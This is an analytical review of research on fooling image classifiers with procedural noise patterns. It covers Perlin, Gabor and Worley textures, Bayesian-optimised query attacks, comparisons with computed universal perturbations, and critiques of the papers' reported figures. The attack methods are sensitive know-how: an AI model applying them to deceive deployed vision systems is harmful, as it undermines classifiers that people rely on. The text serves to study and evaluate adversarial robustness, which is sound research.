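| VGG-19 | 58.5 to 61.2 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
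| ResNet-50 | 53.5 to 54.3 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Inception v3 | 49.0 to 50.7 | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| NAS network | 35.1 to 36.2 | 39.6 | 41.8 |

On Inception v3, the Worley pattern with 100 points has a higher evasion rate than the median Perlin pattern in the main experiment, with only three quarters of the perturbation budget. Given the network's 22.3% error on clean images, the pattern fools it on at least 53% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Worley noise has no bands or stripes, so the effect doesn't depend on those in particular. But Worley patterns contain red dots as well as grey cells, and Yan and colleagues did not separate their effects.

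The same textures had less effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. At the same budget, evasion rates ranged from 17% to 39% across four networks. The three Simplex results for VGG-19 on this dataset match those for a different network to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

All of these classifiers are convolutional networks from the 2010s. Researchers still use Perlin noise as a test attack, but with other settings. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses it against an object detector, which finds and labels the separate objects in a picture. The attack's budget is 30, almost twice that of the main experiment, and it keeps only the sign of the noise, so every pixel changes by the full amount. Damage from a pattern this strong is weak evidence of what would happen at ε = 16.

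### Sensitive and insensitive images

A fooling ratio of 35% could arise in two quite different ways. Every image might change its label under about a third of the patterns, or a third of the images might change under nearly all of them. In the workshop study, Co and colleagues checked this by turning the calculation round and asking, for each image, what share of the 1,000 Gabor patterns changed its predicted label:

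| Network | First quartile of images | Median image | Third quartile of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 18.4% | 60.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 19.8% | 65.6% |

On each network, one large group of images changes label under almost none of the patterns and another under almost all of them, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. On Inception v3, a quarter of the images changed label under about 3 of the 1,000 patterns or fewer. On VGG-19, a quarter changed label under 900 or more.

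The insensitive group is larger with random noise, under which about 60% of the images hardly ever changed label on any of the three networks. ResNet-50 is unusual in that a quarter of its images changed under more than half of the random patterns, while most never changed. The network was presumably already undecided or wrong about many of the easily changed images, since a fooling ratio counts those too.

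The split between easy and hard images explains why trying more patterns on the same photograph brings diminishing returns. If every correctly classified image had a 45.6% chance of being fooled by each new Perlin pattern, independently of the others, ten patterns would leave only 0.2% of the images correctly classified. In the main experiment on Inception v3, 8.4% of them withstood all 1,000 Perlin patterns, and 13.9% withstood all 1,000 Gabor patterns. The first few patterns fool the easy images, so most later attempts are on the hard ones. An attacker would need, on average, over 300 random draws to fool an image that only 3 patterns in 1,000 can change.

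### Which wrong labels appear

Although the attacks are untargeted, the errors are spread very unevenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the preprint, Co and colleagues counted the wrong labels that the networks gave to images altered with random Perlin patterns. The most frequent was "brain coral", a coral covered in winding ridges. It accounted for around 4% of the errors on Inception v3 and on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, where labels such as "quilt" and "zebra" were nearly as common. On the network with the strongest adversarial training, its share was 8%, and no other label reached 2%.

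If the labels were spread evenly, each would come up 0.1% of the time, so "brain coral" was about 40 times more common than that on the ordinary networks. Co and colleagues sort the most common labels into things with fine, dense markings, such as brain coral, zebras and mazes, and fabrics that have printed patterns or hang in folds, such as shower curtains, velvet and quilts. In the published paper, they give shares of 37.8% for "window screen" and 6.0% for "quilt".

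The noise's resemblance to an object could explain some of the errors, such as the label "window screen", which is a fine mesh, and the cat that became a shower curtain. It doesn't explain most of the errors in the preprint, because a label with a 4% share leaves 96% of them to other labels. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a speedboat became a "seashore" under a Worley pattern with 50 points and a "torch" under one with 100. Neither label is an obvious match for a texture of irregular cells, and a seashore is a plausible setting for a speedboat.

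## How few queries does it take to tune a pattern?

An attacker can draw a pattern at random and use it without a single query. They can also spend queries on finding better parameters, either once, for a pattern that goes on every image, or afresh for each image. With Perlin noise on Inception v3 at ε = 16, Co and colleagues obtained these results:

| Use of the noise | What the attacker must see | Queries | Correctly classified images fooled |
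|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, no tuning | nothing | 0 | at least 45.6% (median pattern) |
| One pattern tuned for all images | labels | about 5,000, once | at least 63.2% |
| One pattern tuned per image | probabilities | 7.0 on average per success | 91.6% |

### Bayesian optimisation over four parameters

Co and colleagues tune the noise with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. A setting $\theta$ is one choice of values for the noise's four parameters ($\lambda_x$, $\lambda_y$, $\Omega$ and $\phi$ for Perlin noise). The attacker looks for the setting with the lowest score. For a single image, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. For many images, it can be the share that the classifier still gets right.

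The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For every setting the attacker hasn't tried, it gives a bell curve of plausible scores, with a mean $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $s(\theta)$. It rests on the assumption that similar settings have similar scores, and a function called a kernel says how similar. Co and colleagues use the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

$$k(r)=\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}$$

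where $r$ is the distance between two settings and $\ell$ is a length scale. The correlation between their scores is 1 at distance zero, 0.52 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three. After $n$ trials with scores $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, the model gives

$$\mu(\theta)=k_\theta^{\top}(K+\tau^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(\theta)=k(0)-k_\theta^{\top}(K+\tau^2I)^{-1}k_\theta$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $k_\theta$ holds those between $\theta$ and each tried setting, and $\tau^2$ allows for noise in the scores. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and its uncertainty grows as $\theta$ moves away from the tried settings.

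To choose the next trial, the attacker computes the expected improvement of each candidate, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero:

$$EI(\theta)=s(\theta)\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma)+\varphi(\gamma)\big],\qquad \gamma=\frac{y_{\text{best}}-\mu(\theta)}{s(\theta)}$$

The functions $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the lowest probability of the true label so far is 0.40. For setting A the model predicts 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and for setting B it predicts 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected improvement is 0.022 for A and 0.038 for B. The attacker therefore tries B, even though it will probably be worse than the current best, because its larger standard deviation makes a large improvement more likely.

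The attacker then generates the pattern for that setting, queries the classifier, adds the result to the data and refits the model. Fitting the model and choosing the next setting happen on the attacker's own computer and require no queries. The computing time for these steps grows with the cube of the number of trials, so for attacks on single images Co and colleagues use a faster approximation called a sparse Gaussian process.

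For comparison, they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the slope of the score by changing each parameter slightly and then moves downhill. It often got stuck at a setting that was better than its neighbours but still poor, and had to restart from another random point.

### One pattern for all images

In the universal attack, Co and colleagues tuned a pattern on 50 to 500 ImageNet photographs and then tested it on 5,000 others. The search converged within 100 trials. Each trial, however, means submitting every training image with the new pattern on it, so 100 trials on 50 images are 5,000 queries. The evasion rates on Inception v3, in %, were:

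| Training images | Queries for 100 trials | Perlin, training images | Perlin, 5,000 other images | Gabor, 5,000 other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| 125 | 12,500 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 58.0 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 58.4 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 62.4 |

For Perlin noise, using ten times as many queries improved the result by 1.5 points. Co and colleagues were surprised that so few training images were enough, but the search adjusts only four parameters, so it has little room to overfit to 50 photographs. The drop from 78.0% to 71.4% is about what chance would produce, since a rate measured on 50 images has a standard error of more than 6 points and the search picks the pattern that happened to score best.

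The attacker needs only the classifier's predicted labels and the correct labels for the training images, because the share of wrong predictions can rise or fall gradually.

Tuning with Bayesian optimisation raised the evasion rate from 57.7%, the median for random Perlin patterns, to between 70.2% and 72.9%. The 98th percentile for random patterns was also 70.2%, so a set of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one as good as the weakest tuned pattern. Most of the gain could therefore come from trying many patterns and keeping the best, with or without a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process pools the results of similar settings, which helps when each measurement is as noisy as one on 50 images. L-BFGS reached 69.7% to 71.5%, slightly behind Bayesian optimisation overall but ahead of it with 125 training images, and took up to 250 trials to converge.

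The evolutionary search in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* also uses misclassification rates instead of gradients, but it adjusts every pixel separately. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, recombines and mutates the best ones, and subtracts a penalty from the score when a perturbation is too large. After 64 generations, one perturbation cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% (an evasion rate of 69.1%) and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2% (41.8%). Because the penalty is a soft limit on overall size, not a fixed bound on each pixel, these results don't show whether the larger search space finds stronger patterns at ε = 16.

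### One pattern per image

When an attacker tunes a pattern for a single image, the predicted label alone provides no guidance until the attack succeeds. Co and colleagues therefore let the attacker see the output probabilities and minimise the probability of the true label.

They compared the attack with the bandit attack, which Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, had presented as two to four times more query-efficient than the best method before it. Co and colleagues ran it on the same network and images with the same budget. In this table, the last column is a recalculation that also counts the queries spent on images the attack failed to fool:

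| Attack on Inception v3, ε = 16 | Query limit | Average queries, successes only | Success rate | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% | 15 |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% | 80 |
| Perlin, random settings | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% | 117 |
| Gabor, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 9.8 | 83.1% | 25 |
| Gabor, L-BFGS | 100 | 6.0 | 44.7% | 58 |
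| Bandit | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% | 74 |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% | 429 |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% | 1,170 |

The paper gives the Gabor attack's success rate as 83.1% in its full table of results but 78.3% in the text. The 36.3 for random settings is also calculated. For each image, Co and colleagues divided the 1,000 patterns by the number that fooled it, which gives the expected number of draws until the first success.

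The tuned per-image attack uses 15 queries per image, while the universal attack uses 5,000 in total. The per-image attack therefore needs fewer queries for collections of up to about 340 images. For larger collections it needs more, but it still has the higher success rate.

### The hundredfold saving

Co and colleagues say their attack needs 100 times fewer queries than existing methods. The figure comes from comparing the bandit attack's average of 888 queries with 7.0 or 8.4 for Perlin noise, a factor of 127 or 106. But the averages exclude failed attacks, and the bandit attack was allowed up to 10,000 queries per image.

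Leaving failures out of the average favours an attack that fails on difficult images. The Gabor attack with L-BFGS has the lowest average in the table, 6.0 queries, because it fooled only the 44.7% of images that were easiest for it. The same problem raised the average for the bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues. It averaged 1,117 queries in their own test, which used a smaller budget, but only 703 on the images that the older method could also fool. The higher figure includes harder images that only the bandit attack could fool.

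One remedy is to charge every failure at the full query limit. If an attack with limit $L$ succeeds on a share $p$ of images and takes $\bar q$ queries on average when it does, the cost per image is

$$C = p\,\bar q + (1-p)\,L$$

With a limit of 1,000 queries for both attacks, and failures counted at that limit, the average over all images is 0.928 × 8.4 + 0.072 × 1,000 ≈ 80 queries for the Perlin attack and 0.736 × 224 + 0.264 × 1,000 ≈ 429 for the bandit attack, about five times as many. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) set a precedent by reporting both the average over successes and the average over all images. It used a limit of 2,000 queries, describing 10,000 as unrealistic.

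This measure is also biased, because it depends heavily on the query limit. The Perlin attack averages 80 queries per image, and nine tenths of them are spent on the 7.2% of images for which it never fools the classifier. If its success rate stayed at 92.8% with a limit of 10,000, it would average 728 queries per image, and the bandit attack would use only 1.6 times as many.

Comparing the attacks at equal success rates avoids both distortions, and the published figures are enough to bound the difference. The bandit attack fooled 73.6% of images within 1,000 queries, with an average of 224. To match the Perlin attack's 91.6%, it would have to fool another 18% of images, each of which takes more than 1,000 queries. This would raise its average to at least 376. The average would be at most about 767, because the images it fooled between 1,000 and 10,000 queries took about 2,990 on average,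 and the ones that took the fewest queries can't average more than that. The bandit attack would therefore need between 54 and 110 times as many queries as the Perlin attack's 7.0, assuming that it proceeds in the same way whatever its query limit.

The claimed hundredfold reduction in queries is roughly right for an attacker who can pick easy targets and drop an image after a few dozen failed attempts. The reduction is fivefold for an attacker who must keep trying on every image for up to 1,000 queries.

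### Why so few queries are enough, and why success levels off

Much of the reduction in queries comes from the noise itself. A typical random Perlin pattern already fools Inception v3 on nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the first trial often succeeds. Bayesian optimisation helps mainly with the remaining images. It reached the same 91.6% success rate as 1,000 random patterns, with about a fifth of the queries per success.

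The bandit attack has to find a pattern for each image. It estimates the gradient by submitting slightly changed copies of the image and comparing the outputs. Estimating one value at a time would take 268,204 queries for a single gradient on Inception v3. Ilyas and colleagues use two properties of gradients to reduce this number. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attack can estimate one value for a whole square tile. The gradient also changes little between steps of the attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so each estimate can start from the last. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. In a test with a single gradient step, getting a random 20% of the gradient's signs right and guessing the rest fooled the network on more than 60% of images.

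Procedural noise relies on prior knowledge much more than tiles do. With Perlin noise, the attacker searches only four numbers, far fewer than with tiles, and the formula also builds in a strong assumption about which patterns disturb a classifier.

The drawback is that the success rate soon levels off. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 queries increased the Perlin attack's success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, whereas the bandit attack gained 36.9 points from the same change and another 23.3 from a limit of 10,000. Co and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the limited range of patterns that the noise function can produce. The Perlin results fit this explanation well, since random and tuned settings level off at almost the same success rate. For Gabor noise, the search method is also part of the cause. With 1,000 queries, Bayesian optimisation fooled the classifier on 83.6% of images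 and random settings did so on 86.1%, so the tuned search missed some patterns that would have worked.

### Later query-efficient attacks

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) soon superseded the bandit attack, replacing gradient estimation with random search. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full budget. It then repeatedly changes the perturbation inside a randomly placed square, keeping the change if it lowers the true label's score relative to the highest score among the other labels. The squares get smaller over time.

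The starting stripes are themselves a random pattern made by a simple recipe. On VGG-16-BN, a relative of VGG-19, the median number of queries was 1, so the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. On ResNet-50, starting from stripes instead of random speckle cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

Two groups tested Square Attack again in 2026. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared it with their own attack, RIBA. Like Bayesian optimisation, RIBA fits a cheap model of how the classifier responds and consults it between queries, but its model is a small neural network and its search space has thousands of dimensions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, measured attacks on undefended networks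 as a baseline for a defence. All of these tests use a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 12.75 out of 255, and all the averages count successes only:

| Attack | Tested by | Network | ε | Limit | Success rate | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, tuned | Co and colleagues | Inception v3 | 16 | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | – |
| Square | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception v3 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
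| Square | Krone and colleagues | Inception v3 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| RIBA | Krone and colleagues | Inception v3 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Square | Krone and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | Krone and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 12.75 | 10,000 | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| Square | Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 12.75 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 134 | – |
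| Bandit | Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 12.75 | 1,000 | 87.1% | 252 | – |

Square Attack fools the classifier on nearly every image, with four fifths of the Perlin attack's perturbation budget. It needs many more queries on average, but a small group of images causes most of the difference. In the test by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack averaged 221 queries per image on Inception v3. The hardest 5% of images took an average of 2,779 queries each and contributed about 139 of those 221, while the other 95% took about 86 each. The Perlin attack averaged 7.0 queries on 91.6% of images, which is still only about a twelfth of 86, though its larger budget must explain part of the gap. Square Attack is the better choice for an attacker who has to fool the classifier on a particular image.

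Co and colleagues ran the tuned per-image attack only on Inception v3, so its query count on a transformer is unknown. Square Attack needs a median of 31 queries on Inception v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16. Krone and colleagues take this difference as a sign that Square Attack's stripes suit convolutional networks, and Perlin noise could suit them too.

Some newer attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change, so they can't be compared directly. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses queries to steer an image generator as it reconstructs the photograph. With up to 720 queries per image, this attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%.

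Procedural noise has a clearer advantage when the service returns only labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that attacks that use probabilities need only dozens of queries, while those that use only labels need thousands. Label-only attacks need more partly because they usually start from a heavily altered image and work back towards the original. Drawing random Perlin patterns needs only labels and took 36.3 queries per success on Inception v3. It would also get around defences like the one that paper proposes, which distorts the probabilities to mislead the attacker but leaves the labels unchanged.

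An attacker can avoid this ceiling by using a universal pattern as the starting point for a search over all pixels. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) did this with a universal perturbation and an existing label-only attack on ResNet-50 at ε = 16. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. That perturbation was computed using a surrogate model. A Perlin pattern would need no surrogate, but the saving in queries would depend on how close it comes to a computed perturbation in effectiveness.

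## How do these patterns compare with universal perturbations computed from a model?

A typical random Gabor pattern changes about 55% of VGG-19's predictions. A perturbation computed from VGG-19's weights with a 2025 method changes 98%, with a slightly smaller limit on the perturbation's size. But some older computed perturbations change fewer predictions than random Gabor noise, so the comparison depends heavily on the method and on what the attacker has access to.

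### Pushing one image at a time over the boundary

The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds a universal perturbation out of image-specific ones. It starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of training images. If the current $v$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra change that would,

$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x_i+v+r)\neq f(x_i)$$

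and adds it to $v$. It then clips every entry of $v$ back to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. After several passes through the images, it stops once the fooling ratio on them is high enough. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a deep network, so the algorithm uses a fast approximation called DeepFool.

Suppose each image has only two pixel values, and a perturbation can change each value by at most 10. Image A changes label once the first value rises by 6, image B once the two changes add up to 12, and image C once the first value rises by 13. The smallest perturbation that fools A is (6, 0). Fooling B takes 6 more in total, and the shortest way to add it is 3 on each value, which gives (9, 3). Fooling C would take another 4 on the first value, but clipping reduces (13, 3) to (10, 3). This final perturbation fools A and B but not C.

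With 10,000 training images and ε = 10, the method reached fooling ratios from 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F, a smaller network) on the 50,000 validation images. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, it still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets don't aim at the label at all. They look for the perturbation that most disturbs the output of one hidden layer, expecting the disturbance to grow as it passes through the rest of the network. Write $h(x)$ for the layer's output. For a small perturbation,

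$$h(x+v)-h(x)\approx J(x)\,v$$

where the Jacobian matrix $J(x)$ records how strongly each unit in the layer responds to each pixel value. To get one perturbation for many images, they maximise the total disturbance over a batch:

$$\max_v \sum_j \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q\quad\text{such that}\quad \|v\|_\infty=\varepsilon$$

The solution is called a singular vector of the stacked Jacobian matrices, and the singular value is the largest disturbance that a pattern with a budget of 1 can cause. The exponent $q$ sets how much weight the most disturbed units get. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used $q=10$.

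For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids storing it, because it only needs the products of the matrix with a vector, which deep learning software can compute directly. Writing $J$ for the stacked matrix, and starting from a random $v$, it repeats the step

$$v\leftarrow \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(J^{\top}\psi_q(Jv)\big),\qquad \psi_q(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1}$$

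Each repetition calculates how much $v$ disturbs every unit, gives the most disturbed units extra weight, and maps the result back to the pixels. The sign function then sets every value in the singular vector to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, the largest changes allowed. A striped pattern that shades smoothly between its extremes has smaller values in between, so at ε = 12 its root-mean-square change is about 8.5, compared with 10 for a singular vector at ε = 10.

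The best layer of VGG-19 was the second pooling layer, which comes after only four convolutional layers. Its singular vector had a fooling ratio of 60% at ε = 10, compared with 33% to 52% for the next three layers. The best ratios for the other two networks were 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50, where the first layer worked best. These ratios are lower than those of the 2017 algorithm, but 64 images were enough to get them, and 16 images gave 56% on VGG-19. The calculation took about a minute with 32 images. On the same hardware, the 2017 algorithm took about 10 minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%.

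### Computing a perturbation without images

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, dropped the training images too. They feed the perturbation itself to the network as if it were a photograph, and adjust it until it overexcites every convolutional layer. If $\bar a_i(v)$ is the average activation in layer $i$, they minimise

$$L(v)=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar a_i(v)$$

while keeping $v$ within the budget. They chose a product because it worked better than a sum. One layer with almost no activity spoils a product, so the perturbation has to excite all of them. The idea is that a layer flooded with meaningless activity passes on little about the actual photograph.

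The method still involves some images, since Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out photographs to decide which version of the perturbation to keep. At ε = 10, the method's perturbations changed 81.6% of predictions on VGG-F, 56.4% on GoogLeNet and 43.6% on VGG-19. Computing the perturbation for GoogLeNet took about two minutes, compared with nearly four hours for the 2017 algorithm.

A follow-up method, GD-UAP, replaces the average activation with the ℓ2 norm of the activations (the square root of their summed squares), which gives strong activations more weight. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports a fooling ratio of 71.4% on GoogLeNet for a perturbation computed without images. When both methods could also use images, the new objective raised the ratio from 72.7% to 77.8% on VGG-16, but only from 65.4% to 66.7% on ResNet-152.

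These methods are useful to an attacker who has the network but no photographs like the ones it was trained on. Mopuri and Garg ran the 2017 algorithm on GoogLeNet with scene images from Places-205 instead of images from ImageNet. The resulting perturbation had a fooling ratio of 28.2% on ImageNet, half that of their own perturbation.

### A method from 2025

Most recent algorithms adjust the perturbation to raise the network's average error over batches of images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DM-UAP, which deliberately makes this harder. For each batch, it slightly changes first the network's weights and then the images to make the network more confident in its original predictions, and then updates the perturbation. The next batch starts again from the original weights. The permitted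 changes get larger over 20 passes, so the perturbation has to work against a growing range of slightly different networks and images.

These are fooling ratios at ε = 10, in %, for perturbations computed on the network under attack:

| Network | 2017 algorithm | Singular vector | Fast Feature Fool | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 52 | 47.1 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 60 | 43.6 | 97.8 |
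| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | – | 56.4 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | – | – | 92.9 |

DM-UAP also needs much less data than the original 2017 algorithm. With 500 training images, it still changed 96.6% of VGG-19's predictions, while the original changed 26.1% when Zhang and colleagues reran it under the same conditions.

### Access, strength and cost

The 2019 workshop study of Gabor noise by Co and colleagues is the best source for a comparison, because its results are fooling ratios too, though at ε = 12 instead of 10. The results for VGG-19, in %, are:

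| Pattern | ε | What the attacker needs | With VGG-19's weights | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | 10 | a network | 43.6 | 37.6 to 42.0 |
| Singular vector | 10 | a network, 64 images | 60 | 38 to 48 |
| 2017 algorithm | 10 | a network, 10,000 images | 77.8 | 39.8 to 73.1 |
| DM-UAP | 10 | a network, 10,000 images | 97.8 | 63.0 to 94.1 |
| Gabor, median of 1,000 | 12 | nothing | – | 55.5 |
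| Gabor, best of 1,000 | 12 | VGG-19's predictions | – | 71.4 |

The last column shows how well the computed perturbations transfer from other networks. The highest figures for the 2017 algorithm and DM-UAP come from VGG-16, which is nearly the same network as VGG-19. From any other network, the 2017 algorithm reached at most 45.5%. When Co and colleagues published their results, an attacker without VGG-19 or a very similar network could do better with random Gabor noise than with these older computed perturbations, though the noise had a somewhat larger budget.

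That is no longer true. DM-UAP changed 63.0% of VGG-19's predictions when computed on AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 80.1% when computed on GoogLeNet. The same reversal occurs on ResNet-50. The median Gabor pattern changed 46.8% of its predictions, about as many as a singular vector computed on ResNet-50 itself (44%) or transferred from VGG-19 (47%), while DM-UAP computed jointly on AlexNet and VGG-16 changed 63.9%. Pretrained networks are free to download, so most attackers could use this method.

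Transfer still depends on the substitute network. When Zhang and colleagues computed DM-UAP on vision transformers and tested it on five convolutional networks, the average fooling ratio ranged from 39.5% to 54.6%, depending on the transformer. The perturbation computed on DeiT-B, one of these transformers, changed 47.1% of VGG-19's predictions. Typical Gabor noise changes more, but with a larger perturbation budget. Transfer results also vary between implementations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that their VGG-19 perturbation changed 58.0% of ResNet-152's predictions, but Zhang and colleagues got 30.5% with the same algorithm, even though their version was nearly as strong as the original on VGG-19.

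Computing time matters little, because an attacker has to compute the perturbation only once, and DM-UAP took 2 hours and 21 minutes on VGG-16. The advantage of procedural noise is that it needs neither a substitute network nor any photographs. This would matter most for an unusual target, such as a classifier for images that no public network has been trained on, but the results here all concern ImageNet classifiers.

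### The claim for Simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues concluded that their Simplex and Worley patterns surpass the best universal perturbations computed from models. Their main ImageNet tests, with evasion rates of 35% to 63%, used ε = 0.0465 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 12 out of 255. The comparison with computed perturbations uses VGG-19 alone and ε = 0.04, about 10 out of 255:

| Pattern | Network used to compute it | Evasion rate on VGG-19 (%) |
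|---|---|---|
| Worley, 100 points | none | 56.0 |
| Simplex, 4D | none | 55.2 |
| GD-UAP, without images | VGG-19 | 52.3 |
| Fast Feature Fool | VGG-19 | 51.0 |
| GD-UAP, several versions | other networks | 40.9 to 54.3 |
| Fast Feature Fool | other networks | 49.7 to 51.3 |
| 2017 algorithm | GoogLeNet | 39.9 |

Of the 14 computed perturbations in this test, 12 came from other networks, and the two from VGG-19 itself were made without training images. The noise beat those two by 3 to 5 points, but Fast Feature Fool was the weakest method on VGG-19 in the earlier comparison. The test did not include the most important competitor, a perturbation computed on VGG-19 with training images.

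Published figures give a good idea of how the 2017 algorithm would have done. It changes 77.8% of VGG-19's predictions at ε = 10. VGG-19 misclassifies 29.4% of clean images in the main experiment of Co and colleagues, so the perturbation would fool at least 69% of the correctly classified images. The Worley pattern fools at least 38% of them, or about 42% if it corrects one in ten of the original mistakes. The noise therefore almost certainly fools fewer of these images than the 2017 perturbation, which was already four years old at the time.

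The GD-UAP figures also probably contain at least two copying errors. The rates for the versions computed on VGG-19 and VGG-16 without images match, to four decimal places, the rates for two versions computed on GoogLeNet.

Two other comparisons by Yan and colleagues have similar limits. They found their patterns stronger than Perlin and Gabor noise, but they tested Gabor noise at one fixed setting and Perlin noise at one fixed grid size and sine frequency. In the main experiment of Co and colleagues, the evasion rates of Perlin patterns on Inception v3 ranged from 26.4% to 73.2% depending on the settings drawn, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about the whole family. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues' patterns beat computed perturbations only at budgets of about 8 or more, and they reproduced most of the rival methods themselves because no official results existed for that dataset.

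### How close is the resemblance?

Procedural noise was tried because it looks like universal perturbations computed from a model, and the evidence for this likeness is purely visual. In an appendix, Co and colleagues show Gabor and Perlin patterns next to singular vectors they computed for VGG-19 and point out the similar structure. They consider singular vectors the closest match among white-box perturbations. The workshop paper adds that singular vectors for a network's first layers resemble Gabor noise. Neither paper measures the similarity, nor do Yan and colleagues, who repeat the observation.

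The likeness to early layers is worth taking seriously because networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters that look like Gabor kernels, along with others that respond to blobs of colour. A pattern that strongly disturbs such a layer should therefore contain stripes of the kind its filters detect. Khrulkov and Oseledets also found that larger values of $q$ gave clearer edge-like patterns and higher fooling ratios, up to about $q=5$. In their transfer tests, the edge-like singular vector from VGG-19's second pooling layer worked best, fooling VGG-16 and ResNet-50 more often than those networks' own singular vectors did.

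A pixel-by-pixel comparison of Gabor noise and a singular vector would be misleading, because the result would probably be near zero even if both had exactly the same kind of stripes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet, shuffling the training images each time. The five look alike, but the normalised inner product of any two is at most 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Shifting a pattern can have this effect without changing how its texture looks. If stripes repeat every 8 pixels, for example, shifting them by 2 pixels lowers their inner product with the original from 1 to 0, and shifting them by 4 lowers it to −1.

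The singular vector method suggests a better test. In the linear approximation, the singular value is the largest disturbance that any pattern of a given size can cause in a layer. One could divide $\|Jv\|_q$ for a Gabor pattern by the singular value for the same budget. A ratio near 1 would mean that the noise disturbs the layer nearly as much as the computed perturbation does, wherever its stripes fall. Random speckle would provide the baseline. In 2019, Co and colleagues listed the effect of procedural noise on hidden layers as future work.

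### Weaker members of the same class

The definition of a universal perturbation doesn't depend on how the attacker found it, so a procedural pattern qualifies if it passes the chosen threshold. If the threshold is changing half of VGG-19's predictions, nearly three quarters of the 1,000 random Gabor patterns at ε = 12 qualify. At 70%, only a handful do, and at 75%, none do. The weakest Gabor pattern in the main experiment had an evasion rate of 24.7% on Inception v3, lower than that of random speckle.

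Some procedural noise patterns are therefore universal perturbations, though many fail to qualify, and the share that qualifies depends on the threshold and the network. Other simple formulas can also produce universal perturbations. *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* (2020) uses just two parameters to generate patterns like the spots and stripes in models of animal markings, and tests them as a black-box universal attack.

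The noise plausibly approximates the singular vectors of early layers. The two look similar, neither depends on labels, and they have roughly similar strength on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, although the budgets differ. The approximation can't be exact, because the procedural patterns of Co and colleagues are grey, while a singular vector sets each colour channel separately and can exploit filters that respond to colour.

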